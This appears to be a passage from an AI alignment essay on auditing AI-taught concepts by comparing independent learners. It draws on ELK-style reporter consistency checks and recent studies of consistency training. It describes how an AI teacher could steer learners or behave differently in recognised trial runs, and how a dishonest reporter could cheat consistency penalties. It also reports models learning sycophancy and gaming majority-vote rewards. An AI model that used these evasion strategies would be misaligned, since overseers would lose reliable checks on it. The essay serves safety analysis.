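Comparing learners' answers to "Is this translation correct?" is a bad test, because the question depends on concepts from the course. Suppose the lessons call something in the net a "persistent object" and translate "the same diamond" as "the same persistent object". A learner who started with patterns may think an object persists as long as its pattern does, while one who started with histories may think it needs an unbroken history. Both would approve the translation, but if a thief swapped the diamond for another with the same pattern, they would disagree about whether it was the same diamond.

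To avoid this, the overseers can give each learner the net's record of one day and ask questions she would have understood before the course, such as whether anyone took a stone out of the vault, or whether the camera was filming the pedestal or a picture of it. She needs the new concepts to find the answers, but not to state them. People who never took the course can then compare the learners' answers with each other and with the reporter's. If the learners agree that a stone left the vault but the reporter's answer is that nothing happened, the translation fails. Plain questions also make it less likely that a disagreement reflects two acceptable ways of extending a concept.

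The days must be ones when rival translations lead to different answers, because on an ordinary day everyone will agree whatever they have learned. The learners shouldn't talk to each other until they have answered, or they may all adopt the view of whoever sounds most confident. The AI shouldn't see the questions until it has finished teaching everyone, since it could prepare the remaining learners for them.

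### Five learners and one shared lesson

Suppose a thief took a stone, and each of five learners has an independent 20% chance of having been misled into saying that nobody did. The probability that all five give the wrong answer is $0.2^5$, or 0.032%.

But all five give the right answer only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time, so the overseers reach no decision about two times in three. Looser rules settle more questions but allow more mistakes.

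| Learners who must agree | Accepts the wrong answer | Accepts the right answer | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.03% | 33% | 67% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 74% | 26% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 94% | 0% |

Now suppose that every path includes the same lesson, and that this lesson has a 10% chance of misleading everybody. The chance that all five are wrong is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5 \approx 10\%,$$

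and no number of extra learners will bring it below 10%.

A unanimous answer is worth even less than this suggests. With independent mistakes, five learners who agree are wrong about one time in a thousand. With the shared lesson, they are wrong

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5 + 0.9 \times 0.8^5} \approx 25\%$$

of the time, hardly better than a single learner, who is wrong 28% of the time. With twenty learners, a unanimous answer would be wrong about 91% of the time, because twenty people who each have a 20% chance of a mistake will almost never all be right. Perfect agreement among many people on a hard question can therefore be a bad sign.

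Open questions help with the independent mistakes. If the overseers ask what happened to the stone instead of whether anyone took it, misled learners can be wrong in different ways. If misled learners spread evenly over four wrong answers, all five learners will give the same wrong answer in only about one in 800,000 cases. Open questions don't protect against the shared lesson, which could give everyone the same wrong story.

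A shared lesson could be a separate chapter, a phrase that the AI uses in every explanation, or an assumption that all the learners brought with them. If the AI also picks the paths, the learners' mistakes may not be independent, because for each learner it can look for a path that leads to the same verdict. If it tried to mislead five learners and had an independent 90% chance of succeeding with each, it would mislead all five 59% of the time.

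### Future selves who saw a different advertisement

The 2021 report's closest idea is its proposed defence against subtle manipulation. The viewer whom an advertisement turned into a paperclip enthusiast can't find the fault afterwards, so Christiano and colleagues start from before he watched it. At that point he doesn't know how any of the advertisements he might see would affect his values, so he would trust each of his possible future selves about equally to make decisions for him, and almost all of them would reject the paperclips.

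Christiano and colleagues would therefore judge an outcome by the average over futures that looked equally good in advance. This way, nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even notice that it was manipulative. To stop an AI from making people easy to please instead of helping them, Christiano and colleagues similarly separate the person who evaluates a possible future from the people living in it, so that manipulating those people can't improve its score.

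The appendix relies on the AI to predict what all these future selves would think, including those who met an adversary with a different plan. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could get such predictions from it. They call the approach their best guess and expect many complications in making it precise. Courses are simpler to compare because real people can take several of them, though only a few of the millions of possible paths. Since these people aren't copies of one person, some of their disagreements will have nothing to do with the course.

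### AI-chosen paths against random ones

The advertisement suggests a test for steering. The overseers fix the lessons, the translation and the questions in advance. They then assign some learners to paths that the AI chooses and the rest to paths drawn at random, and compare the two groups' verdicts. The random draw needs the usual precautions for a lottery.

If 90% of the first group approve the translation and only 60% of the second, the AI's choice of path has probably made a difference. The AI could have steered the first group, or it could have taught them better, since a good order helps people understand. To help tell which, the overseers could ask both groups about staged thefts, where the operator knows what happened, and have them judge some translations already known to be wrong. If the learners on AI-chosen paths also catch more of the thefts and reject more of the bad translations,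 better teaching becomes a more plausible explanation. If they approve the bad translations more readily too, the course has mainly made them more willing to approve. Even good results wouldn't rule out steering, because the AI could have explained everything well except the one distinction on which the verdict depends.

If learners in the random group disagree, the cause may be path dependence without steering, since nobody chose their paths for the verdicts they lead to. It may also be ordinary differences between people. To tell these apart, the overseers can give each random path to several learners. If people on the same path mostly agree and people on different paths don't, order is the likely cause.

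The test would need about 32 learners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 60% approval at the usual 5% significance level, and about 360 in each group to detect a difference between 70% and 60%. An average can also hide steering that affects only a few people. If a teacher manipulated only the most susceptible 2% of learners, as some language models did with simulated users, overall approval would rise by at most two percentage points. The learners in the test should also be the ones whose verdicts count, because an AI that recognised a trial run could choose harmless paths for it.

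### Learning to look consistent

A system rewarded for agreement can learn to produce agreement. Christiano and colleagues found this problem when they considered penalising reporters whose answers about different situations are inconsistent, as a human simulator's might be.

In the example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him, which has a 1% chance of happening. The plan also has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera because of some innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same place in the computer's memory. The predictor accounts for both possibilities, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People see nothing special in the feature and would put the chance of tampering at 1%, the same as the chance that the vault stops the robber.

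A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and its reports of the two are independent. The diamond looks safe in half of cases. A human simulator explains this using human beliefs, and humans consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%. It almost never reports both, since either is enough to explain the video. This strong negative correlation comes from human guesswork, so developers could penalise reporters that show it.

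A bad reporter can get around the penalty. It starts with the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that the check would penalise, and adjusts the answers to remove those correlations without changing the predicted video. It could even score better than an honest reporter by overcorrecting. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth.

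Cheating would still be unattractive if it took more computation than honesty. But the bad reporter may need only a model somewhat better than people's to learn where they go wrong. In one illustration, the bad reporter's model is twice as large as the human's, while the predictor's is a trillion times as large. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

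A teacher could play the same game with learners. If it earns a reward only when people on different paths agree, it no longer benefits from a lesson that misleads in just one order and has more reason to use one that misleads in every order. For example, the teacher could use the word "theft" throughout the course only for events that interrupt the pattern on the pedestal. If a machine then swapped the stone without interrupting it, all the learners would say there was no theft, even though "theft" is an ordinary word. Asking them whether a stone left the building would be safer.

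As a precaution, developers can keep the comparison out of the AI's training and use it only as an audit. This is hard to do completely, because if they discard every teaching system that fails the audit and build another, they are still selecting for agreement, though more slowly than training would.

### Witnesses who can't confer

Keeping the learners apart resembles a multi-prover interactive proof, a method in theoretical computer science in which two powerful but untrusted provers try to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. As *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explains, the provers may coordinate their strategies but can't communicate while the verifier questions them, so the verifier can cross-examine them.

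In a standard kind of example, two provers claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier asks each prover for the colour of one country, choosing either two neighbours or the same country for both. If the map has four countries that all border each other, the claim is false, because any colouring with three colours gives at least two neighbours the same colour. If the provers share a colouring, a verifier who asks about one of the six borders at random has at least a one in six chance of catching them, and can repeat the test. If they use different colourings to avoid this, the verifier can catch them by asking both about the same country.

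Christiano and colleagues use this analogy to explain why consistency checks might work. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question, but two provers who can't communicate need a story that holds up under every combination of questions. Finding one is generally infeasible even in exponential time, so honesty is the best policy for a much wider range of claims. A reporter is in a similar position if it has no information about which other situations the developers will compare its answer with.

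The analogy is weakest where learners need it most, in detecting a wrong translation that they share. The provers with the false map get caught because no consistent colouring exists, but a wrong translation can be consistent. The pattern translation gives a coherent answer about every stone on every day, so two learners who have both adopted it will never contradict each other.

The provers also have to be independent. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), which applies the method to proofs in logic, warns that a verifier can't check this in practice and always needs some trust. The method therefore offers safety but is unsuitable where users need security. Learners taught by the same AI clearly have this problem. Questioning them separately doesn't undo that teaching, which can work like a plan they agreed on beforehand, even if none of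 them knows it.

### Training language models to agree with themselves

Language models provide some evidence of what happens when a system is rewarded for agreement. One common method has a model answer the same question many times and rewards it for matching the most frequent answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that this reward pushes the model towards whichever answer it already considered most likely, right or wrong.

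In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained in this way on science questions began answering "0" to unrelated problems. On one problem about preparing a sugar solution and another about the top speed of a wheel, it worked out the right results in its written reasoning, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. Since all its attempts agreed, it got the full reward.

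Training can increase a model's consistency more than its accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) followed a model as it trained on mathematics competition problems. Agreement between its attempts rose much faster than under training with the correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work in which this kind of training helped at first, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own majority votes. Even without such training, consistency can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an earlier study that found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered rephrased questions and how accurate they were.

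The broadest test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that reward or enforce consistency. For example, some kept the answer the model was most confident in, and others trained the model to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint.

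The outcome depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, generally became less common, and with two of the methods it fell in 80% of runs. The tendency to give harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples also generally became less common. But sycophancy usually got worse, and fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The researchers measured it by asking questions such as whether 8 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6) and counting how often the model agreed with the user's wrong answer.

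Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for consistency weakens misbehaviour that varies with the wording or the sample, and strengthens misbehaviour that stays the same. They also prove that generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and that the effect grows with the number of answers. Similarly, developers who try ten courses and keep the one whose learners agree most would be more likely to choose a misleading course than if they picked one at random, if the courses that produce the most agreement are also the most likely to mislead.

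These experiments tested whether a model's answers agreed with each other, so they can't show how often people who took different courses would agree on something false. But they support the same distinction between a stable verdict and a true one. Comparing learners can expose mistakes that depend on the path, but not mistakes that people make on every path, because the learners would agree on those.

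### When most paths go wrong

Christiano and colleagues themselves point out a problem with averaging over paths. Suppose people reason well only in the air they are used to. In slightly different air they feel fine but lose their judgment over the years, so gradually that an outsider can't tell. If an AI averages over many possible atmospheres, most of the people it considers will have lost their judgment. It will take their conclusions for the right ones and treat ordinary air like the marketer's advertisement, as a rare condition that leads to an unusual result.

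They propose using the average unless there is a good argument against it. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people have adapted to. They would not give the same credit to whatever happens by default, because an adversary may have arranged it.

The AI's chosen path, rather than a random one, could be the undistorted baseline. If the lessons have real prerequisites and most random orders ignore them, most learners on random paths will end up confused, and the few who learned in a sensible order will look as though someone steered them. There is no familiar way of learning an alien ontology to use as a standard. Overseers could favour paths that resemble ordinary good teaching, with small steps and plenty of revision, but the experiments on human concepts suggest that a simple first lesson helps in some cases and hinders in others.

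This is a good reason to withhold approval when learners disagree, rather than let the majority decide. Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as problematic if even one reports tampering. A reporter that did well in training but fails later has most likely learned to say what people would believe anyway, so an alarming answer that people wouldn't have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming or simply for being different. Likewise, one learner saying that a stone left the vault should be enough to stop approval, provided that nobody rewards learners for dissenting.

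Overseers would then have to work out who is right, and a method called peer prediction might help. It scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. If a model called the expert gives probability $\Pr(A_t)$ to another participant's answer, and $\Pr(A_t \mid A_s)$ after seeing the answer $A_s$, then $A_s$ earns

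$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

An answer that raises the probability from 50% to 90% earns about 0.59, and one that changes nothing earns zero.

Better-informed participants can often predict the mistakes of others, so the method doesn't simply reward the majority view. Someone who solves a tricky problem can guess where other people will make mistakes, but they can't guess her solution. Likewise, a learner who understands both patterns and histories can predict that someone who knows only patterns will say nothing happened to the swapped stone. The learner who knows only patterns would find it much harder to predict the other's answer. Overseers could therefore ask each learner what she expects the others to answer, and why.

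The results with models are encouraging. Qiu and colleagues started with a model of 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made less truthful. Training it with scores from an expert model of only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness it had lost. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

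They also prove that honesty is an equilibrium, so no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The basic theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, and a second theorem relaxes this assumption if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough. But in these theorems, an honest participant reports her own view, whether or not it is true. If one lesson has misled all five learners, they can all answer honestly and their answers will still predict each other very well.
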